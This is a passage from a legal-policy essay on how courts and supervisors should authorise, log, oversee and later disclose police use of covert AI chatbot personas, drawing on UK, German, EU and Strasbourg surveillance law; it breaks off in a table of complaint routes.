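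If nobody counts as the source, the force could seek approval for directed surveillance instead. This category covers covert surveillance that is carried out for a specific investigation and is likely to produce private information about someone. It would fit reading and storing messages reasonably well, but it does not address befriending people.

Under the Home Office's *Covert Human Intelligence Sources revised code of practice* (2022), an officer who uses a false name to ask to join a suspect's closed online group will probably need approval for directed surveillance. Once the officer has to interact with the members, the force needs approval for a covert source. Under this guidance, a British force using an AI persona like Maya would need covert source approval as soon as the persona began chatting with members.

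The Home Office also accepts that covertly manipulating a relationship may interfere with private life even when the authority learns nothing private. The Strasbourg court has not gone that far for undercover conversations, and a lawyer for the girl in the chat would cite the Home Office's position.

Police forces normally approve their own use of covert sources. A superintendent can approve an informant, and an assistant chief constable can approve an undercover officer. The approving officer should be independent of the investigation "where possible". A local council, however, needs a magistrate's approval before it can use any covert source. A council must therefore go to court before it can have somebody befriend a shopkeeper who sells alcohol to children, while a police force can itself approve placing an officer among environmental campaigners. The force must tell the Investigatory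 Powers Commissioner within seven days.

Many of the code's protections are for the source rather than the people the source deceives. If a force wanted to recruit a real fourteen-year-old to join the football chat, it could do so only in exceptional circumstances and with an enhanced risk assessment. The approval would last four months instead of the usual twelve, with a review at least monthly. An appropriate adult, usually a parent, would have to attend meetings with the child. Software such as Maya needs none of these protections. Using it instead of a child avoids a real danger, but it also removes the strict time limit and the monthly review, which incidentally protected the other children in the chat.

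Germany has a similar gap. Section 110a of its Code of Criminal Procedure defines undercover investigators as police officers who work under a lasting false identity. Such an operation needs the prosecutor's consent, and also a court's consent if it targets a particular accused person or the officer enters a private home. This definition does not cover software, so German police would probably have to rely on their general investigative powers, which are meant for minor intrusions. Even if section 110a did apply, a prosecutor could approve Maya without a court as long as the operation did not target a particular accused person.

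Lawmakers have been slow to respond. The Government of Gibraltar's *Investigatory Powers Bill 2026* keeps the category of "covert human intelligence source", with separate procedures for juveniles and vulnerable adults. SCSP's *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), an American think tank report that supports automating this work, also addresses the problem in a governance chapter that starts with "legal ambiguities and ethical red lines".

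The simplest solution would be to define a covert source by what it does. If a public authority forms a relationship with someone for a covert purpose, the rules on undercover work would apply, whether an officer, an informant or a program conducts the conversation. The judge would then approve an operation, and the order would name a human responsible for it. Extending the present definition to the detective behind the software may work in a police force's first case, but the court would have to treat the detective as having befriended thirty children when the software did so.

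### What an order for a chatbot would specify

An order for a telephone tap is short because a tap only collects information. Maya also acts, so its order has to limit what it does as well as what it collects. The order for the football chat might look like this.

| Item | What the order could state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | One persona, "Maya", aged fourteen, with one portrait and one written life story | Stops the force from adding a second persona when the first fails |
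| Platforms | The named group chat, and private messages with its members | Takes the place of the address or telephone number |
| Categories of people | The suspected adult, known by his user name. Maya may answer other members only as far as its cover requires | Separates the target from everybody else |
| Forbidden topics and acts | No questions to children about family, health, religion or sex. Never the first to suggest a crime, a meeting or a photograph. No declarations of love and no threats of self-harm | A tap needs no such rule because it can't speak |
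| Number of conversations | At most five private conversations at once. With children, only if the child writes first | Replaces the limit that an officer's working day used to set |
| End date | Six weeks from the first message, with an automatic stop | Somebody has to justify every extension |
| Responsible officer | A named inspector who reads all private messages every day and can switch Maya off | Gives the judge someone to question |
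| Bystanders | No risk scores. Investigators lose access to a child's messages within 48 hours unless they bear on the suspicion. An officer contacts child protection services if a child seems to be in danger | Covers the twenty-nine people who are not suspects |
| Software | The product, its version and the full text of its instructions, with no changes unless the judge learns of them | A new version may behave differently |

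The end date, the number of conversations and the list of platforms are much easier to enforce than the forbidden topics, because ordinary program code can enforce them and nothing a child types will change them. A language model receives the forbidden topics as written instructions, which it usually follows but may drift from in a long conversation or when someone pushes it. A second program can check each message before it goes out and block those that break a rule, though it will miss some and block some harmless ones.

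A judge therefore needs more than the text of the instructions. The force could run several hundred test conversations in which testers pose as children, and attach the results to its request. If testers who claimed to be suicidal got a cheerful reply in four out of three hundred conversations, the judge should know before approving the request. This fits an existing Home Office rule that a risk assessment for online work should take account of any gap in technical skill between the source and the officers who oversee it. With Maya, that gap may be very wide.

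The rule on bystanders depends on the British code's distinction between collateral and intended intrusion. Collateral intrusion affects people who are not the operation's intended subjects, and the police must keep it to a minimum. If the police deliberately target people they do not suspect, the code treats the intrusion as intended, and the approving officer must justify it separately for those people. An officer posing as Maya might occasionally answer a child to maintain cover. But if the force sets up the software to start a private conversation with every member, the twenty-eight or so innocent members can no longer reasonably be called bystanders.

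The order also has to set out how a person moves from one group to the other. The boy who boasted about pills should not become a target just because a program raised his score. Before Maya starts asking him about drugs, a human officer would have to write down the facts that justify the suspicion and ask for a change to the order. The code allows some flexibility, since an approval for "Mr X and his close associates" can cover an associate whom the police identify later. That works when the connection to Mr X is itself a reason for interest, which being in the same football chat is not.

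### Operations without a suspect

A product such as Overwatch can look for suspects as well as talk to them, and while it is still looking, the police have nobody to name in an order. A government might then ask for the bulk interception model, which does not require a suspect in advance.

Police forces should not be allowed to use the bulk interception model merely because their software has a wide reach. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted bulk interception mainly for foreign intelligence and for finding new threats, not for ordinary crime. In *Prokuratuur*, the EU's Court of Justice said that access to phone records to fight crime should, as a general rule, cover only people suspected of involvement in a serious crime. It allowed access to other people's data mainly where terrorism threatens vital interests and there is objective evidence that the data would help.

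A middle course suits the most defensible operations. An order may identify premises instead of a person, and a closed group chat resembles a set of premises because it has members, an entrance and a purpose. If three parents have reported that an adult in the chat asked their children for photographs, a judge has facts that tie the crime to the place. In the Hungarian case, the law let officials describe the targets as "a range of persons", and the Court objected because nobody had to show any connection between that range and a terrorist threat. The same objection would apply to an order for "online platforms popular with teenagers", but not to an order for one chat with three complaints.

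A decoy that waits until an adult writes to it, as Sweetie did in public chat rooms, involves far fewer innocent people than one that starts conversations. A judge could therefore reasonably approve a waiting decoy in a named place without a named suspect, but refuse a persona that messages one user after another to see who responds.

For larger operations, the bulk interception cases still offer a good idea, which is to check necessity again at each step as the intrusion deepens. Joining the group, opening a private conversation, storing it and giving it to an investigator are separate steps. In the British case, the Court criticised the lack of internal approval before analysts searched for an identifiable person. By analogy, an officer outside the investigation could approve each private conversation that Maya starts and record why that person was worth approaching. This approval would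 be in addition to the judge's order.

An untargeted operation against political activists aims to find out whether there is a crime, so nobody could show a judge facts about one. The safest rule is to refuse to authorise such operations.

### What the software must record

The European Court of Human Rights concluded that supervision of Russia's interception system was ineffective, whatever formal powers prosecutors had, because the equipment kept no logs. Supervision of a chatbot that keeps no records would be ineffective for the same reason.

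In the same judgment, the Court says that requiring police to show the phone company their authorisation before they get access to someone's calls is an important safeguard, because the company then sees that an order exists. No company makes this check on Maya, because the force opens an account as any teenager would and the platform does not know that the police are there. In this respect every covert chatbot resembles the Russian system of direct access. A partial remedy would be to give the key to a unit outside the investigation, so that the software starts only when that unit has entered a valid order and stops when the order expires. The supplier could do this too, but a company that sells personas has little reason to refuse its customer.

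A supervisor would need several kinds of record.

- **The conversations.** Every message in both directions, with times, including messages that a filter blocked or an officer changed. Blocked messages show how often the software tried to break a rule.
- **The instructions.** The persona's life story, its goals and every later change, with the date and the name of whoever made it. "Find out who sells drugs" and "keep him talking about drugs until he offers some" could lead to similar transcripts for a while.
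- **The model version and settings.** Suppliers update their products, sometimes in the middle of an operation. Most chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so the same version may answer the same message differently the next day. Nobody can reconstruct a conversation later by running the software again.
- **The background material.** Whatever the software knew about a person before it wrote to them, such as social media posts.
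- **The human interventions.** Who read what and when, who approved or rewrote a message, and who ignored a warning.

When several people share one online persona, the British code requires each of them to be clearly identifiable within the authorisation. Software can meet that requirement more easily than people can, as long as someone configures it to.

Keeping complete records conflicts with the Court's ruling in the Russian case that automatically keeping clearly irrelevant material for six months was unjustified. What the girl wrote about her parents' divorce is clearly irrelevant to the investigation, but if the force deletes it at once, no supervisor can find out whether Maya asked her about it. The best answer is probably for investigators to keep the evidence they need but lose access to her messages within a day or two. A sealed copy of the messages would go to the supervisor, who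 would delete it after checking that part of the operation, or after a fixed period at the latest.

If fifty personas send a total of 10,000 messages a day and one of those messages is dangerous, an inspector who reads a random one per cent will find a dangerous message about once every hundred days. Random samples can show whether the operation generally follows its order, but they will miss most rare dangers. The supervisor therefore also needs alerts for particular conversations, for example when a child mentions self-harm or violence at home, when somebody asks whether a persona is real, or when a filter blocks several messages in a row. An officer has to receive the same alerts immediately, because a supervisor's review a week later would be too late to protect a child who is being beaten.

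### Who supervises now

No supervisory body exists for covert chatbots in particular, but several have part of the job.

| Supervisor | What it can do | Weakness in Maya's case |
|---|---|---|
| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Receives notice of undercover officers within seven days, inspects forces, comments on approvals | The notice rules cover people, not software |
| Data protection authorities in the EU | Obtain access to personal data that the police process, order them to delete it or ban the processing | Examine the data, not the conduct of an undercover operation |
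| Market surveillance authorities under the AI Act | Investigate breaches of Article 50 on their own initiative or after a complaint | If the exemption applies, there is no breach to pursue |

The British commissioner's office (IPCO) comes closest to what the Strasbourg court expects. Its Judicial Commissioners have held high judicial office, and it can look at individual operations, but its powers over covert sources are limited. A Judicial Commissioner may comment on the approval of an undercover officer, and the approving officer "will wish to consider" the comments. British law also lets authorities approve crimes that a source commits to keep cover. According to IPCO's guide *The Powers*, the authority must notify a Judicial Commissioner of such an approval within seven days, but the commissioner cannot quash it. Supervisors had stronger powers in the cases that the Strasbourg court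 has approved. The German commission could end an interception at once, and in Britain material from an unlawful telephone tap had to be destroyed as soon as the commissioner discovered it.

Data protection authorities have more direct power over what happens to the messages. The EU's 2016 directive on data protection in police work already requires logs whenever an automated system collects, changes, consults, discloses or erases personal data. For consultation and disclosure, the logs must show the reason, the time and, as far as possible, who did it. They would show that an inspector opened the girl's messages on a Tuesday, but not why Maya asked the question the girl was answering.

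Under the AI Act, market surveillance authorities check compliance with Article 50. The European Commission gives the maximum fine as €15 million or, for a company, 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. In Maya's case, the supplier would usually face the fine, not the force. But because the exemption has conditions, the authorities could ask a force which law authorises Maya and what safeguards that law contains, and treat the chatbot as an ordinary undisclosed one if the answer is poor. It is unclear whether an office that otherwise checks product safety will want to question the police about a live operation. The Act's rules on automatic logging will not help it much, since they apply to high-risk systems, and the list of high-risk police uses includes profiling but not undercover conversation.

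A data protection authority can check whether the force kept a message too long, and a market surveillance authority can check whether the exemption applies. Neither is specifically responsible for the most important question, which is whether Maya should have become a lonely boy's closest friend. In countries where a judge approves undercover operations, the judge could keep that responsibility, but only if the police report back. The Russian courts that approved telephone taps never learned the results, so they could not check whether the police had kept to the order. An order for a chatbot could require a report halfway through and another at the end, with the number of people Maya talked to, how many of them the police suspected, and every rule the software broke.

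Supervisors must also publish enough for outsiders to judge whether they do their work. Russia's prosecutors reported only in secret and did not separate interceptions from other measures, and Hungary's minister reported twice a year to a parliamentary committee but did not publish the report. The Court criticised both. British police also disclose little about their software. Public bodies in Britain can publish records of the algorithms they use in a standard form, but police forces don't have to, and only two police records had appeared as of 2025, according to Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*. Supervisors could start by publishing annual counts of covert AI operations, people contacted, suspects identified and orders refused.

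### Delay, secrecy and cost

The courts already allow police to act first in urgent cases and have the action reviewed soon afterwards. This answers the objection police officers will raise, that they can't always wait for a judge when pursuing a predator. Hungarian law let the head of the service order surveillance alone for up to 72 hours, and the Strasbourg court thought this should be enough for any case in which waiting for a judge would lose critical time. The EU's court also accepts urgent access if a review follows within a short time.

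The exception for urgent cases needs limits. Russian police could tap a phone for 48 hours without a judge's approval, and the judge could then decide only whether the tap could continue, not whether the emergency had been real or what should happen to the recordings. In a covert AI operation, the judge should also be able to decide whether the emergency was real and what happens to the material collected. The Home Office sensibly does not treat a case as urgent if the officers created the urgency themselves or neglected to apply in time. Most covert chatbots will not qualify as urgent anyway, because a judge can read the request while staff prepare the persona's biography, portrait and an account that looks lived-in.

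Secrecy is a weaker objection to judicial approval than delay. When Russia withheld police tactics from its judges, the Court replied that there are ways to protect sensitive information and still give people a fair procedure. A chatbot's tactics are its instructions, so a judge who can't see them is approving an operation without knowing what it will do. A judge with security clearance can read the instructions without revealing them to criminals.

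The workload is a fairer objection. If a force wants fifty personas, a judge may have to read fifty requests, and somebody has to store and inspect the logs. The British code reduces the paperwork by letting one approval cover several sources if their activities, their targets, the risks and the likely effect on other people are the same. Under that rule, ten identical decoys in one chat room could share an order, but Massive Blue's shy teenager and divorced activist personas would need separate ones.

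A few hours of a judge's time would also add little to the price of the software. Pinal County's contract came to $360,000 for up to fifty personas, or at least $7,200 each. Supervision would cost more because people have to read the conversations, and a force that saves officers' time by automating them would have to use some of that time for checking. A force that cannot afford to have anyone read what its software writes to children should run fewer personas.

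## Should people be told afterwards that they were dealing with an AI?

Judges and inspectors can check a covert operation, but the people it affected may never learn it happened. European judges have been deciding since 1978 when a state must tell people it monitored them. Broadly, the state may keep quiet while telling them would harm an investigation, but it needs a much better reason to keep quiet permanently.

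### The Strasbourg rule

In *Klass*, the European Court of Human Rights did not require West Germany to tell everyone whose calls it had monitored. The court repeated its reasons in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015). The threat that prompted a telephone tap may last for decades after the tap ends, and a letter to the target might reveal how an intelligence service works, where it is active or who its agents are. Failing to notify someone is therefore not in itself a breach of Article 8, but the authorities should tell the person as soon as they can do so without jeopardising the purpose of the surveillance.

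Germany's case in *Klass* and *Weber* was stronger because the independent G 10 commission, not the intelligence services, made the final decision on whether to notify each person who had been monitored.

The Court has been much stricter with countries that did not tell people they had been under surveillance and gave them no other way to complain. In 2007 it ruled against Bulgaria and Romania because, without notice, the remedies in their laws were "theoretical and illusory". Russia allowed people to ask about a wiretap, but only if they already knew about it and had not been proved guilty of a crime.

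In *Kennedy*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Britain did not have to notify people of secret surveillance, because anyone who suspected it could complain to a tribunal. In *Ekimdzhiev and Others v. Bulgaria*, the Court combined this with its earlier rulings and held that if people have no remedy that works without notice, the state must notify them in all cases, once doing so no longer jeopardises the purpose of the surveillance. A government can therefore choose between telling people afterwards and giving them a tribunal they can approach on suspicion alone.

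The tribunal is a poor substitute for telling people afterwards that they were dealing with a covert state chatbot, because a child who believes that the chatbot "Maya" is a real person would not know there was anything to ask the tribunal about.

### Human agents in disguise

The closest precedent for a covert chatbot is *Case of Green Alliance v. Bulgaria*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in February 2026. Green Alliance, an environmental association, challenged regulations that let Bulgaria's national security agency place officers in private organisations. These "agents on cover" concealed only that they worked for the agency. The Court held that its principles on covert surveillance apply equally when people know whom they are talking to but not that this person collects information for the state.

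This ruling helps the children in the football chat much more than *Lüdi* did. But it concerned an association's correspondence and premises, and the judges did not decide whether such an agent would also interfere with private life. They also noted that the detailed requirements may need adjusting for this kind of surveillance.

Bulgaria never told anyone about these agents. The Court described this as "not necessarily problematic in itself", because telling an organisation that an agent had worked there would often reveal who the agent was. The Court still counted this against Bulgaria, because people who did not know about the agents could not go to court. The government suggested that they could sue the agents personally, but the judges thought this had "an air of unreality" when nobody could find out who the agents were.

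The Court's main reason for accepting that people need not be told about human agents hardly applies to software. An exposed officer may face revenge or have to move house, but a chatbot faces neither risk. The reason would still apply if a real informant had introduced the chatbot to the group, or if an officer had appeared there under the same false name, because disclosure could expose that person. Otherwise, a police force that wants to keep a chatbot secret after the investigation has ended needs a different justification.

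### How a duty to notify can fail

Bulgaria's reformed law requires a supervisory body, the National Bureau, to notify people who were unlawfully surveilled, unless this would defeat the purpose of the surveillance, reveal techniques or endanger an undercover agent. *Ekimdzhiev* contains figures on these notifications.

| Year | Surveillance warrants | Complaints to the Bureau | Notices sent |
|---|---|---|---|
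| 2014 | 7,604 | 27 | 4 |
| 2015 | 4,034 | 108 | 10 |
| 2016 | 4,885 | 86 | 5 |
| 2017 | 4,624 | 133 | 2, both to one person |

That is 21 notices for 21,147 warrants, or about one per thousand. The comparison is rough, since several warrants may concern one person and a low number of notices could mean that the police rarely broke the law. But the Court objected to the rule itself, because people are also entitled to learn about lawful surveillance. It found the notification arrangements "too narrow" for both surveillance and access to communications data, according to its Registry's *Information Note on the Court's case-law 258* (2022).

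Even people who asked did not get a clear answer. The Bureau told some of them that they had "not been subjected unlawfully" to surveillance, which could mean either that nobody had monitored them or that the monitoring was lawful. In one case it later emerged that there had been surveillance, with irregularities serious enough for a court to exclude the evidence.

The same kind of reply caused confusion in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Kanev and Bulgarian Helsinki Committee v. Bulgaria* (2026). Krasimir Kanev, who chaired a human rights association, asked the Bureau in 2021 whether anyone had put him under surveillance. Three services told the Bureau that they had not, and two gave classified answers. The Bureau then wrote to Kanev that it had found no sign of unlawful surveillance. The government later told the Court that this reply showed there had been no surveillance at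 all, and members of the public would probably misread it in the same way.

A notice can also contain too little information to be useful. Under its internal rules, the Bureau gives the numbers of the application and the warrant, the authorities involved and the dates. In 2021 a Sofia court dismissed a claim for damages because the notice did not describe what the applications or warrants contained, so the court had no basis for finding the surveillance unlawful.

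If police forces adopted the Bulgarian model for chatbots and wrote only to people they had wronged, the children would hear about Maya only if a supervisor had already found a breach. They would never get the chance to point one out. Forces could easily adopt the model, though, because it sounds reasonable.

### Stricter rules elsewhere

In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), a case about police access to stored communications data, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that authorities must notify the people affected as soon as doing so can no longer jeopardise the investigation (paragraph 121). The judges regarded notice as necessary for people to use their right to a remedy, and did not offer states a tribunal as an alternative. They set no deadline and left the procedure to national law. The ruling does not directly cover messages that people send to the police's own chatbot.

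The EU's data protection rules for police work also let people ask whether an authority holds data about them. Bulgaria's version requires an answer, normally within two months, once the reason for secrecy has ended. In *Ekimdzhiev* the Court saw no sign that anyone had ever learned about surveillance this way.

Section 101 of the *German Code of Criminal Procedure* (2024) is the most detailed of these national rules. Who is entitled to notice depends on the measure. After an undercover operation, it is the target, anyone else the operation significantly affected, and people whose private home the officer entered. KriPoZ (2023), a German criminal policy journal, published a draft law that would also cover people whose home an informant entered. Under section 101, the notice must state that the recipient has two weeks to ask a court to review the operation.

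German authorities may postpone the notice if it would endanger the investigation or someone's life, health or freedom, and they must record why. In undercover cases they may also consider whether they want to use the officer again. After twelve months only a court can allow further delay. The court can also agree to waive notice permanently, but only if it is almost certain that the conditions for notice will never be met. Germany's constitutional court upheld the reformed rules in 2011.

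Courts use this power to limit delay. In BGH's *Verdeckte Maßnahmen im Ermittlungsverfahren* (2021), an investigating judge at the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) allowed a further delay of five months and refused the rest of the request. BGH's *Zurückstellung der Benachrichtigung bei verdeckten Maßnahmen* (2021), on the same decision, reports that the judge considered how much weight the affected person's interests carry as the delay grows, and what follows if an investigation stalls without good reason.

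Wiretap law in the United States has a shorter deadline. Within 90 days after a wiretap order ends, the judge must have a notice served on the people named in the order, stating that it existed, when it applied and whether the police intercepted anything. The judge may also notify other people whose conversations the police intercepted if this is in the interest of justice, and may postpone the notice for good cause.

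Until 2021, South Africa did not require the state to tell people that it had intercepted their communications. Sam Sole, a journalist at the amaBhungane investigative centre, discovered that the state had tapped his phone when part of a conversation turned up in court papers. In its *amaBhungane* judgment, the Constitutional Court found the interception law unconstitutional, partly because it did not require notice, and wrote an interim rule. The agency must notify the subject within 90 days after the interception order expires and confirm to a judge within another 15 days that it has done so. A judge can delay the notice by up to 90 days at a time, for up to two years in total.

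### One persona, 2,000 people

Suppose two people have died from pills bought through a public chat server. A judge allows the police to run one persona there, "Leon", a nineteen-year-old student who can't sleep. The operation lasts 90 days, from 1 March to 29 May, and Leon exchanges messages with 2,000 people. With 1,940 of them, he exchanges only a greeting or a question about prices. The other 60 conversations last for weeks. Five are with people who become suspects, and 55 are with others, including a young woman who tells Leon she hasn't slept since her mother died. The police know the suspects' names but have only user names for everyone else.

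None of the national notice rules was written for software that holds conversations. American wiretap law would not even require a court order if the police or their program counted as a party to the conversation. The table therefore shows what would happen if each rule applied to Leon.

| Model | Who would hear about Leon | When | Who can allow more delay | What they would learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
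| Strasbourg, if there is no tribunal open to anyone | The people concerned, as far as notice does no harm | No fixed date | National law decides; an independent body in Germany's case | Enough to seek a remedy |
| Britain in *Kennedy* | Nobody | Never | Not needed | Nothing |
| *Tele2* | Arguably all 2,000 | Once notice no longer endangers the investigation | National law decides | Enough to seek a remedy |
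| Germany | The five suspects and those of the 55 whom Leon significantly affected | As soon as it is safe | A court, from 29 May of the following year | That there was an operation, and how to have a court review it |
| United States | Anyone named in the order, and others the judge chooses | By 27 August | A judge, for good cause | That there was an order, its dates and whether it produced anything |
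| South Africa | The subjects of the order | By 27 August | A judge, for two years at most | That they were subjects |
| Bulgaria | Only people whom Leon monitored unlawfully | No fixed date | The Bureau | Reference numbers, authorities and dates |

The woman who lost her mother has the strongest interest in knowing. The police would probably tell her under the German rule. Under the American rule she would be told only if a judge chose to include her, and under the South African rule she would not be told at all. Notification deadlines designed for telephone taps work well for Leon, but the lists of who must be notified don't, because they focus on the target and nearly everyone Leon talks to is not the target.

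### What individual notice would cost

To send letters to all 2,000 people, the police would first have to identify 1,995 of them by asking the platform for account details and internet companies for the names behind the connections. This would create a list of people who had visited a server where others sell pills, almost none of them suspects. The list would be the most sensitive record of the whole operation, even though the duty to send the letters is meant to protect privacy.

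Under German law, the authorities investigate a person's identity in order to notify them only if this is justified, given how deeply the measure affected that person, how much effort identification would take and what harm it would do to them or others. For the 1,940 people who only exchanged a few words with Leon, it would almost never be justified.

Other people may also open the letters. A husband who opened his wife's letter might learn that she had been asking about sleeping pills. The police would normally write to a child's parents, so in the football chat case the girl's parents could learn that she had been talking to strangers about their divorce.

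The police can avoid most of this by sending the notice through the account that Leon used, since they can do that without knowing users' real names. The message would look like a scam, though, and scammers would soon copy it. It should therefore contain a reference number that people can check on the supervisor's website without giving their names. Some users will have closed their accounts by then, and the police would have to keep Leon's account open until the notices have gone out.

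A single post on the server would be enough to inform the 1,940 people. It would say that the police ran Leon's account and give the dates. The police would not have to identify anyone, and the post would not reveal who had confided in Leon. However, it can't go out early, because the suspects use the same server and would see it.

Published statistics would help parliament and the press but not the woman who couldn't sleep. American law already requires prosecutors to report roughly how many people's communications each wiretap intercepted, and a similar figure for chatbots would have shown that Leon talked to 400 people for every suspect. A public register would do more, because once an operation is no longer secret, its entry could give the platform, the dates and the persona's user name. People could look up an old friend who had disappeared, even if the server no longer existed. But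 a register only helps people who think of looking, so it should supplement the notices.

The best combination for Leon is probably individual notice to the five suspects, private messages in the app to the other 55, a post on the server for everyone else, and an entry in the register. This is more than any of the national models requires, but it takes little work. Sixty messages can be written in an afternoon, and a program that could hold 2,000 conversations can deliver them.

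The police might propose to delete the bystanders' messages instead of notifying them. A Council of Europe recommendation on police data partly supports this, because it requires notice, where practicable, only if the police have not deleted the data they collected secretly. Deletion is reasonable for people who only asked Leon about prices. It isn't enough for the woman who wrote to him every night, because the police did more than store her data. Deleting her messages would also destroy the evidence she would need for a complaint. The supervisor should therefore keep the sealed copy of her messages until she has received the notice and had time to respond.

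### Does the notice have to mention AI?

The notice rules for surveillance do not answer this question, because telephone taps do not involve impersonating a person. Article 50 of the AI Act does not answer it either, because it does not require the police to disclose the AI later where the law-enforcement exemption applies.

A government could argue that it's enough to tell people there was a police operation, because their right to go to court is the same whether an officer or a program wrote the messages. Not mentioning the AI might also be kinder. The woman who wrote to Leon about her mother may find it easier to believe that a police officer read her messages at night and felt sorry for her.

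The case for mentioning AI is stronger. The exemption exists so that the police can detect and prosecute crime. Once that purpose no longer requires secrecy, there is no reason to withhold what everyone else who runs a chatbot has to disclose at the start. People also need the information to understand what happened to them. If the notice doesn't mention that Leon was software, the woman may think that the police arrested a real student, or go on looking for him. Without knowing this, she also can't complain that the software asked questions the judge had forbidden, or ask whether a program had scored her.

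For one of the 55, the notice could read like this:

> From 1 March to 29 May, the police used the account Leon_19 on this server. Software wrote its messages, and there is no real Leon. An officer read your conversation on two days. You are not a suspect. The supervisory authority will keep a sealed copy of your messages until 30 November and then delete it. You can use the reference number below to check that this notice is genuine, read your messages or complain, without giving your name.

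The message should also offer a way to speak to a human, since some recipients will be upset. German law waives the notice if an affected person's overriding interests weigh against it. That exception makes sense if the notice would expose a victim to a violent partner, but it should not let the police withhold embarrassing news on the grounds that people would rather not know.

### The objection that notice reveals methods

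Police forces will object that 2,000 people, including criminals, would learn how covert chatbots work. The objection has some merit, because recipients could compare their conversations, notice that Leon always answered within a minute or never mentioned his flatmates again, and teach others what to look for. They would also learn which kinds of server the police watch.

The method can't be secret, since the law that authorises it has to be public and companies advertise such products. A notice doesn't have to name the supplier or reveal the software's instructions. Recipients who can read their old messages see only what they have seen before. The notice would make the persona Leon useless, but the police can replace a persona much more easily than a trained officer. The German rule that protects an officer's future work should therefore not apply to software.

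A continuing investigation is a better reason for delay. According to BDK's *BGH zur Zurückstellung der Benachrichtigung des Betroffenen über verdeckte Maßnahmen* (2021), a page published by the German detectives' association, the Federal Court of Justice accepts delay for as long as there is a justified expectation that covert work will yield more evidence. Police using a chatbot that can keep going for years can nearly always expect to learn more. A law on covert chatbots should therefore set a maximum delay, as South Africa did, and require a judge to decide on each extension within that limit.

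Intelligence services have the strongest case for never telling people, because they may be interested in the same person for decades. In *Kanev*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that such a service may refuse even to confirm that it holds information about somebody. But it treated that refusal as an interference in its own right, and required the state to compensate for it with an independent authority that can see all the material and make binding decisions. Bulgaria lost the case because it had no such authority. Police have a weaker case for silence once they have closed an investigation and charged or cleared the suspects, because they have little left to protect.

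## What remedy is there for someone who cannot prove covert AI was used on them?

Suppose the police never tell anyone that a program wrote the messages from Leon, the sleepless student. Ines, the young woman who wrote to him about her mother's death, becomes suspicious because he always answered within a minute, never sent a voice message and disappeared on 29 May. A newspaper then reports that the police have bought AI personas for use on chat servers. Ines wants to complain, but a court normally expects claimants to prove what happened to them, and the only proof is on a police computer.

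Roman Zakharov could not prove that his calls had been intercepted in Russia. According to the European Court of Human Rights, the St Petersburg City Court held that he had not shown even a danger of interception. To do so, he would have had to prove that the phone companies had acted unlawfully, which was what he wanted the court to determine.

### Who may complain in Strasbourg

Normally a person can complain to the Strasbourg court only about a measure that directly affected them, and the judges do not review laws in the abstract. Surveillance has been an exception since *Klass*, but by 2015 the Court was applying the exception in two ways. In some cases, applicants had to show a "reasonable likelihood" that the security services had collected information about them. In others, the existence of a surveillance law was enough, because it threatened everyone who used a telephone.

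In paragraph 171 of its Zakharov judgment, the Court settled on a single test for who can complain about secret surveillance. The Court considers whether the law could affect the person, either because they belong to a group it targets or because it lets the authorities monitor any user of a communications service. The Court also considers the remedies in the person's own country. If people who suspect surveillance have no effective remedy there, they need not show any risk that the state monitored them. If they do have one, they must show that their personal situation puts them potentially at risk.

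The European Court of Human Rights reasoned that where nobody can challenge secret measures, widespread suspicion of abuse is not unjustified. A state with a good tribunal for such complaints therefore faces fewer challenges to its laws in Strasbourg.

What Ines must show to bring a complaint depends on where she lives. If her country's law lets the police use covert chatbots on any online platform and its courts require proof that one was used on her, she can complain simply because she uses such platforms. If the country has the same law but also a tribunal that investigates suspicions, she has to show that she is potentially at risk of being targeted. Having read the newspaper report would not be enough, but she could probably show this because she spent three months on a server where two people had bought fatal pills, and talked every night to an account that later disappeared.

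A person who cannot prove covert AI was used on her is in the weakest position in a country where no law mentions chatbots and the police rely on their general powers. She could still complain, because the test covers secret measures as well as laws that permit them, but she would have to show that the practice exists. A purchase contract or an official's admission should be enough, but an online rumour would not. The Court would have good reason to accept modest evidence, because otherwise the states with the worst rules would be the hardest to challenge.

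Even if Ines is allowed to complain, the government can argue from *Lüdi* that a law permitting chats with undercover agents does not interfere with private life. The judgment on Bulgaria's "agents on cover" has weakened that argument, and it never applied to the stored messages.

Applicants must also try any effective national remedy before they go to Strasbourg. A criminal trial usually doesn't count, according to the Registry of the European Court of Human Rights, because a criminal court can consider whether to admit the evidence but not whether the surveillance breached Article 8. In *A.L. and E.J. v. France* (2024), two people complained that France had extracted users' data from a closed communications network. They did not have to admit using the network, since that would have required them to incriminate themselves. By the same reasoning, the boy who joked about pills could complain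 about Maya without confirming that the account was his.

The two applicants still lost because they had not used a remedy available in France, even though they lived in other countries. This could be a serious obstacle with chatbots, which can talk to people across borders. A teenager in Leeds who suspects that a friend was a police chatbot might have to find out that the police were French and then start her case in a French court.

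### What Article 13 requires

Article 13 guarantees an effective remedy, and a person needs only an arguable complaint to claim it. In *Klass*, the Court accepted that during secret surveillance this can only mean a remedy "as effective as can be" in the circumstances. An independent check may be enough while the measure is secret. Once it is revealed, the person must have a remedy of their own within a reasonable time.

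In *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000), Romania's intelligence service had a file that described Aurel Rotaru, a lawyer, as a former member of a far-right movement. The service had confused him with another man of the same name. Romanian law gave him no way to challenge the storage of the information or correct it, and the Court found a violation of Article 13. Software that links user names to real people could easily confuse people in the same way.

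*Segerstedt-Wiberg and Others v. Sweden* (2006) added that the body handling the complaint needs real powers. Five people had asked what information the Swedish security police held about them and received only some of it. One entry alleged that a man had advocated violent resistance to the police at demonstrations in 1969. Sweden had several supervisory bodies, but its ombudsman could not make binding decisions, and the board that monitored the police registers could not order records to be deleted or corrected. The data protection authority had wider powers, but the government did not show that they worked in practice. The Court again found a violation of Article 13.

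An inspector's check would probably be enough for Ines while Leon is still writing to people. After that, she needs someone who can change what is in the file. But the stronger duty begins only when the measure becomes known, so a state that never discloses an operation could claim that only the weaker duty ever applies. Rules on later notification are therefore very important for remedies.

### Four ways to complain

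| Route | Who can use it | What it can order | What Ines would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Investigatory Powers Tribunal | Anyone who believes that an authority used covert powers on them unlawfully | Compensation, deletion, cancellation of the authorisation | The findings if she wins, otherwise very little |
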